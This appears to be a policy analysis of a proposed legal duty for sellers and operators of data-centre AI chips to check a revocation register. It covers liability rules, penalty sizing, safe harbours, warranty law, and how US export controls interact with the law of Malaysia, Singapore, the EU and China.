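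Other registry proposals have the same gap. An early one appeared in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, CNAS, 2023). According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), it would require owners to report which chips they possess, transfer and decommission. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) suggests that producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a ledger, which auditors could use to assign liability for diversion. The research group Convergence Analysis evaluated a similar American policy in 2024 and identified a harsher sanction, under which foreign companies that did not report could lose access to American supply chains, including future AI chips.

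Some proposals make a particular holder responsible for a chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes whoever last held an unfinished chip responsible if it disappears between the factory and its first owner. An international directory then records the owner of each finished chip and must be updated when the chip is resold or damaged. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the same principle to finished chips, with random audits of the records. These proposals give each holder a reason to care where a chip goes next, but they do not require a buyer to check its history.

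A seller could try to escape that responsibility by reporting a sale that never happened. A forum post, *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, therefore proposes requiring the buyer to confirm each transfer in the register. A legislature could easily add a status check at that step, because the buyer would already be looking at the chip's entry.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to proposing a compulsory check. Customs agencies would inspect shipments of chips, verify their registration and seize "undeclared or blacklisted hardware". But this duty would fall on officials rather than on sellers or users, and it would not cover domestic sales, which don't pass through customs.

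Two other proposals focus on who may sell or transport chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would require sellers to apply for licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with good records might be exempt if they reported every resale. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* would certify distributors and require them to use pre-approved logistics companies, which would report to BIS.

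A chip could also enforce its own revocation. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A smuggled chip would stop working if its licence was not renewed, so dealers would not need to check its status. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that attackers could use such a mechanism to disable computing infrastructure, and that it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. A legal duty to look up serial numbers carries less risk of such an attack and could start sooner, but smugglers can ignore it.

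| Proposal | Main duty | Must a seller or buyer check status? | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* | Keep an ownership directory up to date | No | None set |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Report transfers | No | Liability for diversion |
| CNAS, 2024 | Renew each chip's operating licence | No | The chip stops working |
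| Convergence Analysis | Register new chips; report transfers | No | Loss of access to US supply chains |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | License sales; report resales | No | Fines, criminal charges or a supply ban |
| CNAS, 2025 | Report transfers that involve a foreign party or place | No | EAR penalties; Entity List |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Keep a chain of custody | No | The last holder answers for diversion |
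| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Register chips and transfers | No, but customs agencies must | Seizure |
| CSIS | Use certified distributors and approved carriers | No known duty | None known |

### A short model rule

A basic duty to check could fit into five provisions:

1. A commercial seller must look up every data-centre AI chip in the register no more than 24 hours before delivery.
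2. A data-centre operator must check each chip within 30 days of receiving it, and every 30 days after that.
3. Nobody may knowingly sell or run a chip that the register lists as revoked for diversion.
4. Anyone who gets that result must tell BIS within two business days and keep the chip where it is.
5. Sellers and operators must keep the signed results for five years.

The five years match the EAR's existing recordkeeping period. The other numbers are illustrative, and a drafter could reasonably choose differently in each provision.

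### Who has to check?

The duty to check could fall on the seller, the buyer, or both. Sellers are well placed to check because they are professionals, have the serial numbers, and can stop a sale before any money changes hands, but a dishonest seller will skip the check or forge the result. A buyer has more reason to check, since it could end up with a chip it isn't allowed to use. Requiring both to check duplicates some work, but the second lookup takes very little effort.

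The central tracking body that CSET recommends would spare thousands of dealers from checking revocation status themselves, a task some would do badly. But it could not stop a sale it did not know about, so it would work better alongside dealer checks than in place of them.

Small buyers are the main candidates for an exemption. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* would allow one for individuals as long as they buy only a small fraction of the chips. The threshold of 100 items in CNAS's draft serves a similar purpose, but it would be too high for a status check. CNAS estimates that the average vendor of smuggled chips sells about 200 a year. If sales were even, that would be 50 a quarter, which is below the threshold. The draft also counts "items" in an export category that includes whole computers, so 100 items might mean 100 servers with 800 chips. Looking up a chip's status takes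 much less work than filing a report full of names and addresses, so it is reasonable to apply the duty from the first data-centre chip and exempt consumer graphics cards.

### At sale, at installation or every month?

A check at sale can prevent the transaction, but it usually relies on a serial number, whereas a check at installation can confirm the chip's identity. Only repeated checks can catch a chip whose diversion is discovered after installation.

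This hypothetical example assumes that the law covers domestic sales. On 1 March 2027, a dealer in Texas looks up an H100 in the register, which lists it as "good". On 10 March, BIS revokes the chip for diversion, and the register shows this the same day. On 20 March, the dealer sells and delivers the chip to a data centre in Virginia without checking again. The data centre never checks the chip and is still running it in June.

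| Rule | The dealer on 20 March | The data centre on 20 March | The data centre in June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers must check within 24 hours before delivery | In breach: its result is 19 days old | No duty to check | No duty to check |
| Holders must check every 30 days, starting within 30 days of receipt | Not in breach: its next check is due on 31 March | Not in breach | In breach: its first check was due by 19 April |
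| Nobody may knowingly sell or run a revoked chip | Not in breach, unless it suspected a revocation and avoided finding out | Not in breach, on the same condition | Not in breach, until it learns of the revocation |

None of the three rules catches both companies, so the model rule combines them. Compliance also depends on how old a clean result may be. If the first rule accepted results up to 30 days old, the dealer would have complied despite selling a revoked chip.

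CNAS's reporting rule would not have prevented this sale either. If the buyer were abroad and the batch were large enough, the dealer's report would be due on 30 April, 41 days after the sale. BIS could then compare the serial number with its list of revoked chips, but the chip might be elsewhere by then.

The register could also send alerts to anyone who had looked up a chip in the previous 60 days. The dealer would then have learned of the revocation on 10 March, and even the knowledge rule would have covered the sale. But a smuggler who had looked up the chip would get the same alert and know that BIS had noticed.

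How often operators must check probably matters less. With checks every 30 days, a newly revoked chip would run for 15 more days on average. Daily checks would reduce that to about half a day, a small gain if the diversion took a year to discover. Daily checks add little work for an operator that already runs automatic attestation, but a law requiring them would need to allow for more outages.

### Strict liability or knowledge?

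CNAS argues that the current rules encourage companies "to know as little as possible about who ultimately owns exported chips". If a duty to check applied only to people who already suspected a problem, that incentive would remain. The case for strict liability is good, because a company can always comply with the duty and BIS can easily tell whether it did.

Strict liability for selling a revoked chip is harder to defend because a dealer could be liable for a sale that no amount of care would have prevented. For example, a dealer might check at 9:00, hand over the chip at 9:10 and learn later that BIS had revoked it at 9:05. Supporters of strict liability could still argue that dealers would take more care and that courts would not have to investigate what anyone was thinking.

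The model rule therefore uses strict liability for a missed check and requires knowledge for an illegal sale. The check makes that knowledge easier to prove, because a dealer who performs it cannot easily claim ignorance of the result. Criminal penalties could still require wilfulness, as they do under existing export law.

### When the register does not answer

The rule has to distinguish between getting no answer from the register and getting the answer "unknown". Getting no answer usually means there is a technical fault. "Unknown" means the register is working but has no entry for the chip, which would be common at first because most existing chips would not be in it yet.

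If the register is down, the stricter rule for a sale is to make the dealer wait until it is back. For a dealer paying 8 per cent annual interest on a $12.8 million lot of servers, a two-day delay costs about $5,600. If the law let sales go ahead during an outage, a smuggler would have a reason to cause one. But a rule that always made dealers wait would let an attacker stop all sales by keeping the register down. The law could allow a sale after, say, five business days of an outage confirmed by the register's operator, provided the seller checked later and took the chip back if it turned out to be revoked.

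A data centre could keep running its chips during an outage, provided it recorded each failed attempt and checked again when the service returned.

For "unknown" chips, the law could give owners a year to enrol them and ban sales of unenrolled chips after that. Smugglers could use that year to enrol their own stock. Asking for the first invoice and any export licence would make this harder, but honest owners of old chips may have lost those papers.

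### What should happen after a hit?

The consequences should depend on the reason for revocation. A sale should stop if the reason is diversion, but could go ahead after a key leak if the seller tells the buyer about it. If the issuer has only suspended the certificate, the parties can wait for a decision.

A duty to report hits would give BIS badly needed information about smuggling. According to CNAS, BIS lacks a clear picture of how much smuggling occurs, where, and who is involved, and has one officer responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Each report would include a serial number, a place and the name of whoever offered the chip. But the duty could deter people from checking chips they already own, in case they have to report themselves. Strict liability for missed checks would counteract this, as would a promise that BIS would not use a prompt report to punish an innocent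 holder.

Under existing law, a dealer who obeyed an instruction to keep the chip in place could violate General Prohibition Ten, which covers storage. The new rule would have to authorise storage until BIS replied, and ideally set a deadline for that reply.

The law generally bars banks from telling customers that they have reported a suspicious transaction. A similar ban would make little sense for chips if sellers could look up the same revocation entry. The seller may also be innocent or know why the entry is wrong.

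### What record proves the check?

The seller would keep, with the invoice, a reply signed by the register that shows the chip's identity, its status, the reason for any revocation and the exact time. This is better evidence than a screenshot of a web page, which anyone can edit. The signed reply still does not tie the identity number to the physical chip, so the operator's record from installation should include the chip's own signature.

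BIS would not have to inspect every record. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip, and propose that accredited auditors, company compliance teams or BIS trace random samples. Random sampling would also work well for detecting missed checks. If a large dealer skipped one check in 20, an auditor who examined 60 random sales would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing record.

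### How large must the penalty be?

A seller who cares only about money will make an illegal sale if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To deter the sale, the law therefore needs:

chance of detection > gain ÷ penalty

Suppose a chip has a list price of $30,000, the penalty is twice that price, and a smuggler can charge an extra $15,000 for it. The penalty deters the sale only if the chance of detection exceeds 15,000 ÷ 60,000, or 25 per cent.

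The $15,000 is an illustration, and an estimate from CNAS can replace it. In press reports of smuggling that CNAS collected, the median price was 1.3 times the list price. CNAS calculates that smugglers who moved 100,000 chips a year would make a gross profit of $900 million, or $9,000 per chip. Using $9,000 lowers the threshold to 15 per cent. That estimate is based on a small number of reports, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and premiums may have changed since. It also leaves out the smugglers' costs, and including them would lower the threshold further.

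| Decision | Seller's gain | Penalty | Detection must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggle a chip, with the illustrative premium | $15,000 | $60,000 | 25% |
| Smuggle a chip, with CNAS's median premium | $9,000 | $60,000 | 15% |
| Sell a revoked chip that has no lawful buyer | $30,000 | $60,000 | 50% |
| Skip the check on a chip with a 1% chance of being revoked | $300 | $3,000 | 10% |

Even 15 per cent looks far off. CNAS's median estimate is that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. In arguing for a $122 million budget increase for BIS, CNAS points out that the increase would pay for itself if it led to civil penalties for 2,100 H100s a year, which would be 1.5 per cent of the estimated total. At that rate, a $60,000 penalty costs a smuggler $900 per chip on average, a tenth of the premium. The penalty would have to be $600,000 per chip to deter someone who thought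 only about money. This calculation leaves out prison and trading bans, which may worry a dealer more than a fine.

The third row of the table matters most for revocation. A dealer who discovers a revoked chip in its own stock cannot sell it legally. If it also cannot return the chip or get a refund, it loses the whole $30,000 unless it sells illegally. Its incentive to do so is therefore much larger than the smuggling premium, and a right to a refund would reduce that incentive more cheaply than a larger fine.

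The last row shows why a penalty for skipping the check is useful. Auditors can find missing records far more easily than BIS can find smuggled chips, so a modest fine may be enough for ordinary stock, but it would not be enough for a suspicious lot. If the dealer thinks there is an even chance that a chip has been revoked, it gains $15,000 on average by not checking, and a 10 per cent risk of a $3,000 fine is too small to deter it. For suspicious lots, the law would need a fine that rises with the value of the sale, or would have to rely on the rule that wilful avoidance can prove knowledge.

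### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it has carried out a specified check. Without one, a dealer gets little benefit from checking, because a "good" result might not protect it if the chip later proves to be smuggled, and a "revoked" result gives it knowledge that BIS can use against it.

Under American environmental law, a buyer of contaminated land can avoid liability for cleaning it up by making "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. Key parts of the investigation must be no more than 180 days old at the time of purchase, and the buyer must take reasonable steps to deal with the contamination afterwards. A chip law could copy both conditions, though with the age of the check limited to hours or days.

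If the statute said that anyone with a "good" result was not liable, buyers could ignore other signs that chips had been diverted. For example, a reseller might offer a broker H100s at 40 per cent below the market price, in crates with unexplained Shenzhen freight labels, and ask for payment to an unrelated company. If nobody had discovered the diversion yet, the register would still return "good", and the broker could buy the chips without liability despite all three warnings. Smugglers would also have a reason to sell quickly through dealers who checked, before the chips were marked as revoked.

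The simplest remedy is to deny the safe harbour to anyone who knew of the diversion. But a dealer can legally "know" of a diversion without being certain of it, so an honest dealer might worry that BIS would find warning signs in hindsight. The protection might then be too uncertain to encourage anyone to check. The law could instead treat a clean check only as a reason to reduce the penalty, which is safer for BIS but protects dealers even less.

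A rebuttable presumption looks like the best compromise. If a dealer had run a fresh, complete check, a court would presume that it did not know about the diversion, but BIS could rebut that presumption with evidence of other red flags. The broker in the example would lose, while a dealer that bought at a normal price with plausible papers would win unless BIS had specific evidence against it. The presumption should apply only if the dealer checked every chip in the lot, since otherwise it could check only the ones it expected to pass.

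### Who bears an innocent buyer's loss?

If a company buys a chip in good faith and BIS revokes it a month later, someone has to bear the loss. In the United States, working out who bears it starts with Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods. Under Section 2-312, a seller warrants that "the title conveyed shall be good, and its transfer rightful". The warranty applies even if the seller did not know of the problem.

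This clearly helps the buyer of a stolen chip. A thief has no title to pass on, so the true owner can reclaim the chip and the buyer can claim against the seller. Diversion is different because a smuggler's front company has usually paid for its servers, so it owns them even though exporting them to China was a crime. Even if it tricked the supplier into the sale, it can generally pass good title to a good-faith buyer under the UCC. The last buyer may therefore lawfully own a chip it cannot use.

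The buyer could argue that the transfer was not "rightful", or that a revocation casts enough doubt on the chip to breach the warranty of title. Courts have accepted similar arguments about vehicles. In *Colton v. Decker* (1995), South Dakota's highest court found a breach of the warranty after police impounded a truck with conflicting identification numbers. No known case applies this reasoning to an illegal export, and a seller could answer that an export violation has nothing to do with ownership.

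A second warranty, in section 2-314, may fit better. It requires a merchant's goods to "pass without objection in the trade", and a chip revoked for diversion hardly would. But sellers can exclude this warranty by selling "as is", which is common for used equipment. Those words do not normally exclude the warranty of title, which the UCC lets sellers limit only through specific language or circumstances that make the limit clear.

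The time limit for a warranty claim is normally four years from delivery, even if the buyer discovers the problem later, so a buyer whose chip is revoked in the fifth year would usually be too late to claim. Returning the chip for a refund, the usual remedy, could violate General Prohibition Ten unless BIS approved the return. If the government seizes the chip, the buyer may get no compensation, because the general federal protection for innocent owners does not cover seizures under some customs and export laws.

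Buyers can protect themselves better with a contract. A promise that the chip is "not revoked at delivery" is weak. If a chip was diverted in January, sold on 5 March and revoked by BIS on 10 March, the seller would have kept that promise. The buyer should ask the seller to promise that nobody exported the chip illegally before delivery, and to agree to refund the price if the issuer later revokes it on that ground. The buyer could also hold back part of the payment. On a $12.8 million purchase, it might hold back 10 per cent ($1.28 million) until the chips had passed a check at installation and one each month for six months.

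A statute could make the refund compulsory. Each buyer would then claim from its own seller, and the loss would move back along the chain until it reached someone whose seller had vanished or gone bankrupt. The loss would often fall on the first honest dealer to buy from the smuggler. That is harsh, but this dealer had the best chance of noticing something wrong, and the risk of loss gives it a strong reason to check.

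### Objections to a duty to check

CNAS expects its reporting duty to be a "minor and manageable cost", because large sellers probably track their chips already and small ones sell few. The prediction is reasonable, but CNAS offers no measurements. Convergence Analysis argues that registration at manufacture would be cheap to enforce because NVIDIA and AMD have more than 95 per cent of the market. Their market share supports that claim, but it is weak evidence of what lookups would cost the many resellers that would have to perform them. The best evidence that mass lookups can be cheap comes from Europe's pharmacies.

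Sastry and colleagues warn that a government database of computing resources would attract spies, and that staff who moved between the regulator and a company could take commercial secrets with them. They suggest limiting a chip registry to large operators or particular chips, and point out that American businesses already have to report cash payments above $10,000. That precedent shows that governments can impose reporting duties, but not that they can keep a chip database secure. CNAS's draft would have owners email BIS spreadsheets of serial numbers and addresses, which gives little reason to expect that the data would be secure.

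A register that returned only a chip's status would reveal much less to dealers, but its operator would still learn from the queries who was about to trade which chips. If NVIDIA ran the register, it would learn about sales of used chips that compete with its new ones. Letting dealers download the whole list would solve this, but there would then be no central log of who had checked. To prove they had checked, dealers would need their own records and the signed version number of the list they used.

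The registry proposals contain little about wrong entries. If a mistaken revocation held up a $12.8 million lot for 30 days, interest alone would cost about $84,000 at 8 per cent, and the buyer might go elsewhere. A law could require the issuer to state its grounds, answer a challenge within five business days and compensate owners for careless errors. The European medicines system provides some evidence that operators can greatly reduce false alerts over time, but nobody has tested this with chips.

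A duty to check could harm the second-hand market, because buyers might avoid used chips if any of them could suddenly become unsaleable. Economists would typically reply that a register would help honest sellers. When buyers can't tell good used goods from bad ones, they offer less for all of them, as George Akerlof showed for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). If one used chip in a hundred is diverted and a buyer who gets one loses $25,000, a rational buyer will offer about $250 less for every chip. A register that identified half of the diverted chips before sale would roughly halve that discount. But it would also increase the risk for buyers of the other half, because BIS might never have found those chips without it. There seems to be no data on which effect would be larger.

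The designer also has a conflict of interest, since it may sell a new chip whenever a used H100 becomes unsaleable. A statute could guard against this by listing the permitted grounds for revocation and leaving findings of diversion to BIS.

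## Would a duty to check bind people outside the United States?

A duty to check could legally bind people outside the United States. Congress has already authorised BIS to control what foreign companies do with certain chips in foreign countries, so requiring a reseller in Kuala Lumpur to look up a chip before selling it would extend existing law. Whether the reseller would obey depends mainly on how much it needs American chips, customers and lenders. No other government is known to require a status check on AI chips.

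### How US export law follows a chip

BIS's authority depends on the item, not on the nationality of whoever holds it. The EAR cover anything in the United States and anything of American origin anywhere. Many H100s arguably fit neither description. NVIDIA designs them in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a finished server can go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

BIS covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment derives from it. Every leading chip factory uses such equipment, so the rule covers nearly all of NVIDIA's accelerators. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-chip version of the foreign direct product rule. BIS had added more rules of this kind in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product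 Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

Suppose an eight-GPU server takes the following route and never enters the United States:

1. A Taiwanese manufacturer ships it to a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur. This is a reexport, and since 19 November 2026 it has needed a BIS licence.
2. That company sells it to another Malaysian company in Johor. This is an in-country transfer and needs a BIS licence too. Malaysia's own permit rule does not apply, because the server stays in the country.
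3. The Johor company sells it to a broker in Rotterdam. This is a reexport under American law, and Malaysia requires 30 days' notice.
4. The broker sells it to a data centre in Frankfurt. To BIS this is one more reexport, though it may not need a licence. To the EU it is a sale within the single market, which for most goods needs no export licence at all.
5. The data centre switches the server on. Nobody has exported or transferred anything.

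A duty to check before delivery would fit all four shipments and sales, since BIS already regulates each of them. ECRA expressly covers reexports and in-country transfers "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". The monthly check in the model rule would be harder to impose in Frankfurt, because running a chip is not an export. General Prohibition Ten covers use, but only by someone who knows of a violation. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so a drafter who wanted monthly checks abroad would need to write that requirement into the statute. BIS could also make the checks a condition of its licences.

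Foreign courts may not accept the American view of who is bound. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, cited the ban when it failed to deliver seismic instruments. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, partly because Sensor was a Dutch company. A chip made with American technology has a closer link to the United States than those instruments did. Still, a European dealer who cancelled a sale because of an American revocation could be sued at home for breach of contract, unless the contract allowed the cancellation.

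### What BIS can do to a company it cannot fine

Courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties, so a dealer in Johor with no assets in the United States could ignore a BIS fine for failing to check whether a chip had been revoked.

Criminal cases are also difficult. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a serious crime in both countries, and failing to look up a serial number is not a crime in Malaysia, though lying to a supplier about the result might be. A suspect who travels can be arrested in a third country. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, in Vancouver in 2018 at the request of the United States, and she spent almost three years on bail there. But American prosecutors had charged her with deceiving a bank, which is a crime almost everywhere.

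BIS has much more power over supply. In April 2018 it cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts for breaking an earlier settlement. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. It agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to get the ban lifted.

BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List without a trial. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions expanded to more Chinese, Russian, other entities* describes a round of listings that included two companies in Malaysia and one in Singapore. Anyone supplying the listed companies with anything covered by the EAR then needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default, with some exceptions. The reasons for the listings included misleading behaviour during American inspections. BIS could presumably treat a forged status check the same way.

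In November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in Southeast Asia over suspected diversion, which the company denies. Malaysia responded by ordering the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven firms, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

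Lenders had reacted even earlier, before BIS announced its new rule. On 13 November, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that banking executives had seen about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres stall. The estimate comes from unnamed bankers, but it suggests that fear of losing access to chips can affect companies BIS has not accused of anything.

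Blacklisting works poorly against people who can change their company's name. A smuggler can set up a front company for one purchase and abandon it before BIS lists it.

### The licence requirement for five countries

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these countries because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. In March, American lawmakers had asked Commerce to take the harsher step of suspending chip licences for several Southeast Asian countries until it had a robust way to verify end users, according to The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026).

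The requirement does not apply to chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the shipper meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one for the same servers. The same rule contains the separate control on data centres that serve Chinese customers.

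Chinese companies cannot avoid the advanced chip license requirement by buying through an office abroad. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026 (Wise, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*). The requirement dates from November 2023.

The five-country requirement gives BIS a convenient way to impose a status check abroad. Most sales of advanced chips to non-American companies in these countries now need its approval, and it could require a status check before delivery as a condition of each licence. It could also ask American companies to include serial numbers in their reports. Neither step would need a new act of Congress, but both would miss sellers who never apply for a licence.

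BIS also threatens foreign governments. Commerce will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the foreigners involved. The rule's summary does not define "tolerate". Ignoring a list of diverted chips on a country's territory might count, but no one has tested this, and BIS is not known to have used the threat against any country.

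### What Malaysia requires

Malaysia has the most relevant law of the five. On 14 July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began to control exports, transit and transhipment of advanced AI chips. Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, a trader compares the chip with a list of technical thresholds. The main one is a total processing performance of 4,800, about a third of an H100's. If the chip meets a threshold, or the trader can't tell whether it does, they email a form to MITI at least 30 days before the shipment. MITI then decides whether a permit is necessary.

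The form asks for the chip's model, maker and quantity, the end user, whether anyone has sanctioned or flagged that user, and whether the country of origin has authorised the reexport. It does not ask for serial numbers or certificate status. The guideline also tells traders to screen for red flags, such as a shell company as the buyer or a shipment to a free-trade zone with no clear onward destination. As in BIS's guidance, most of these red flags concern the customer and the route. A trader could complete the procedure for 512 revoked chips without learning that they were revoked.

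It is not entirely clear when the duty arises. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) requires a permit for all such shipments. But the ministry relied on a "catch-all" power. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that, under this power, traders must give notice if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect misuse, notably in weapons of mass destruction. A trader with no suspicion might therefore argue that the duty never arose. The guideline makes that argument hard to sustain, because it sets penalties even for unintentional breaches. The maximums are five years in prison for an individual and RM10 million (about US$2.5 million) for a company, and they double for deliberate breaches.

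Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate had imported its own servers and chips, and that this required no licence (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). It added that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take them into account.

That position softened quickly. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Reuters that data centres should comply with the new American rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal reexports by data-centre tenants. The next day, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported that the government would review shipments with help from customs.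 Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts its data-centre and cloud investment at RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

On 1 December Johari asked the United States to name the companies importing NVIDIA's chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules without their names, as The News International reports. The government would use the names to track shipments in a public registry. It is also considering a law that would require anyone planning a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and how many GPUs it would bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The registry could identify a revoked GPU if the government added serial numbers, but a count of GPUs could not. No text of either measure appears to be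 public.

Malaysia's cooperation has limits. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepts American conditions on American companies but will not let those conditions keep Chinese firms from investing or making chips in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

### A fraud case in Singapore

Singapore is using ordinary fraud law to prosecute alleged false statements about the end users of servers. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes charges against Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim, key officers of three companies in the Aperia group. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. A fourth defendant, Li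 Ming, faces charges over similar statements to Super Micro. Each fraud charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025) gives an early figure for the size of the case. Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026, and his lawyer called the charges "misconceived", according to The Edge Singapore. There appears to be no verdict yet.

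The alleged crime is lying to the supplier, so prosecutors do not have to prove a breach of American export law. If a server maker asked buyers to promise to check chips before reselling them, a buyer who promised dishonestly might commit fraud in Singapore, even though Singaporean law imposes no duty to check. A dealer who never made such a promise would not face this charge for failing to check.

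Singapore's ministers, like Malaysia's, hold that their country need not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two ministries responded to the November rule by saying they were studying its details. Neighbouring countries also reacted cooperatively. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reports that Thailand promised closer scrutiny of data centres. It also reports that Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026, in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with no GPUs in them.

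### Taiwan, Japan and the European Union

These three control exports of sensitive technology, but none is known to make a seller or buyer verify a chip's status.

| Place | Closest existing rule | Duty to check a chip's status? | Position on 6 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysia | Notice, and if required a permit, before advanced chips leave or pass through | No | In force since July 2025; registry and data-centre law under discussion |
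| Singapore | Fraud law; permits for strategic goods | None known | Prosecution pending |
| Taiwan | Permits for "strategic high-tech commodities"; a list of restricted buyers | None known | In force; Huawei on the list since June 2025 |
| Japan | Permits for listed goods; end-use checks for many others | None known | In force; end-use controls widened in October 2025 |
| European Union | Permits to send listed dual-use goods out of the EU; end-use controls on others | None known | In force; no general licence for sales between members |

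A revocation could still matter under these laws, because exporters generally have to report or refuse shipments they know are for a forbidden military use. But a chip smuggled past American controls is not necessarily meant for military use, so a dealer in Osaka who saw "revoked: diverted" might have no duty under Japanese law to act.

The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. It covers only the laws listed in its annex, which mainly concern Cuba and Iran and do not include the chip controls. The statute therefore does not stop a Dutch broker from complying with an American duty to check, but in China complying can be illegal.

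### The conflict with Chinese law

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to satisfy American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator is not known to have published evidence of any.

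Revoking a chip's certificate does not disable the chip, but a Chinese official might not care much about the difference. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of 10,000 H100s in Chinese data centres at BIS's request, the revocation would confirm the suspicion that an American company can act against hardware in China on Washington's orders. This is another reason for a chip designer to let BIS handle revocations when chips are diverted.

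China's Commerce Ministry would probably warn that complying with a US duty to refuse revoked chips might break China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. That law forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and those who suffer losses can sue in Chinese courts. Separate rules from the same year let the ministry forbid compliance with particular foreign laws. In May 2025, after BIS published its guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the ministry warned that anyone who enforced the guidance, or helped to enforce it, might break the 2021 law.

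Suppose a Singaporean cloud company with a subsidiary in Shanghai agrees to buy used servers from a Chinese dealer. The register returns "revoked: diverted", and the company cancels the order. American law required it to cancel, because buying the servers would violate General Prohibition Ten. The dealer could sue in Shanghai and argue that the buyer had carried out a discriminatory foreign measure. The buyer's best answer is that the revocation applies to the chip regardless of who owns it and does not single out Chinese companies. How a Chinese court would rule is uncertain. The buyer would be safer if the contract made a clean status check a condition of the sale, because it could then rely on the contract rather than American law.

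Looking up a chip is less risky than refusing it, since the lookup alone harms nobody. Reporting the result may be riskier, because China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A report to BIS about servers in Shenzhen could well violate that ban. A duty to report that made no exception for such conflicts would force companies with staff in China to break one country's law or the other's.

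### Who would comply, and who would not?

An American duty to check would most influence companies that expect to buy the next generation of chips, including the foreign branches of American cloud companies, server makers and their authorised distributors, and large neoclouds. These companies would not risk losing access to future chips to avoid a quick lookup. Data centres with bank loans have a further reason to check, since a lender is unlikely to accept servers as collateral if BIS might declare them diverted.

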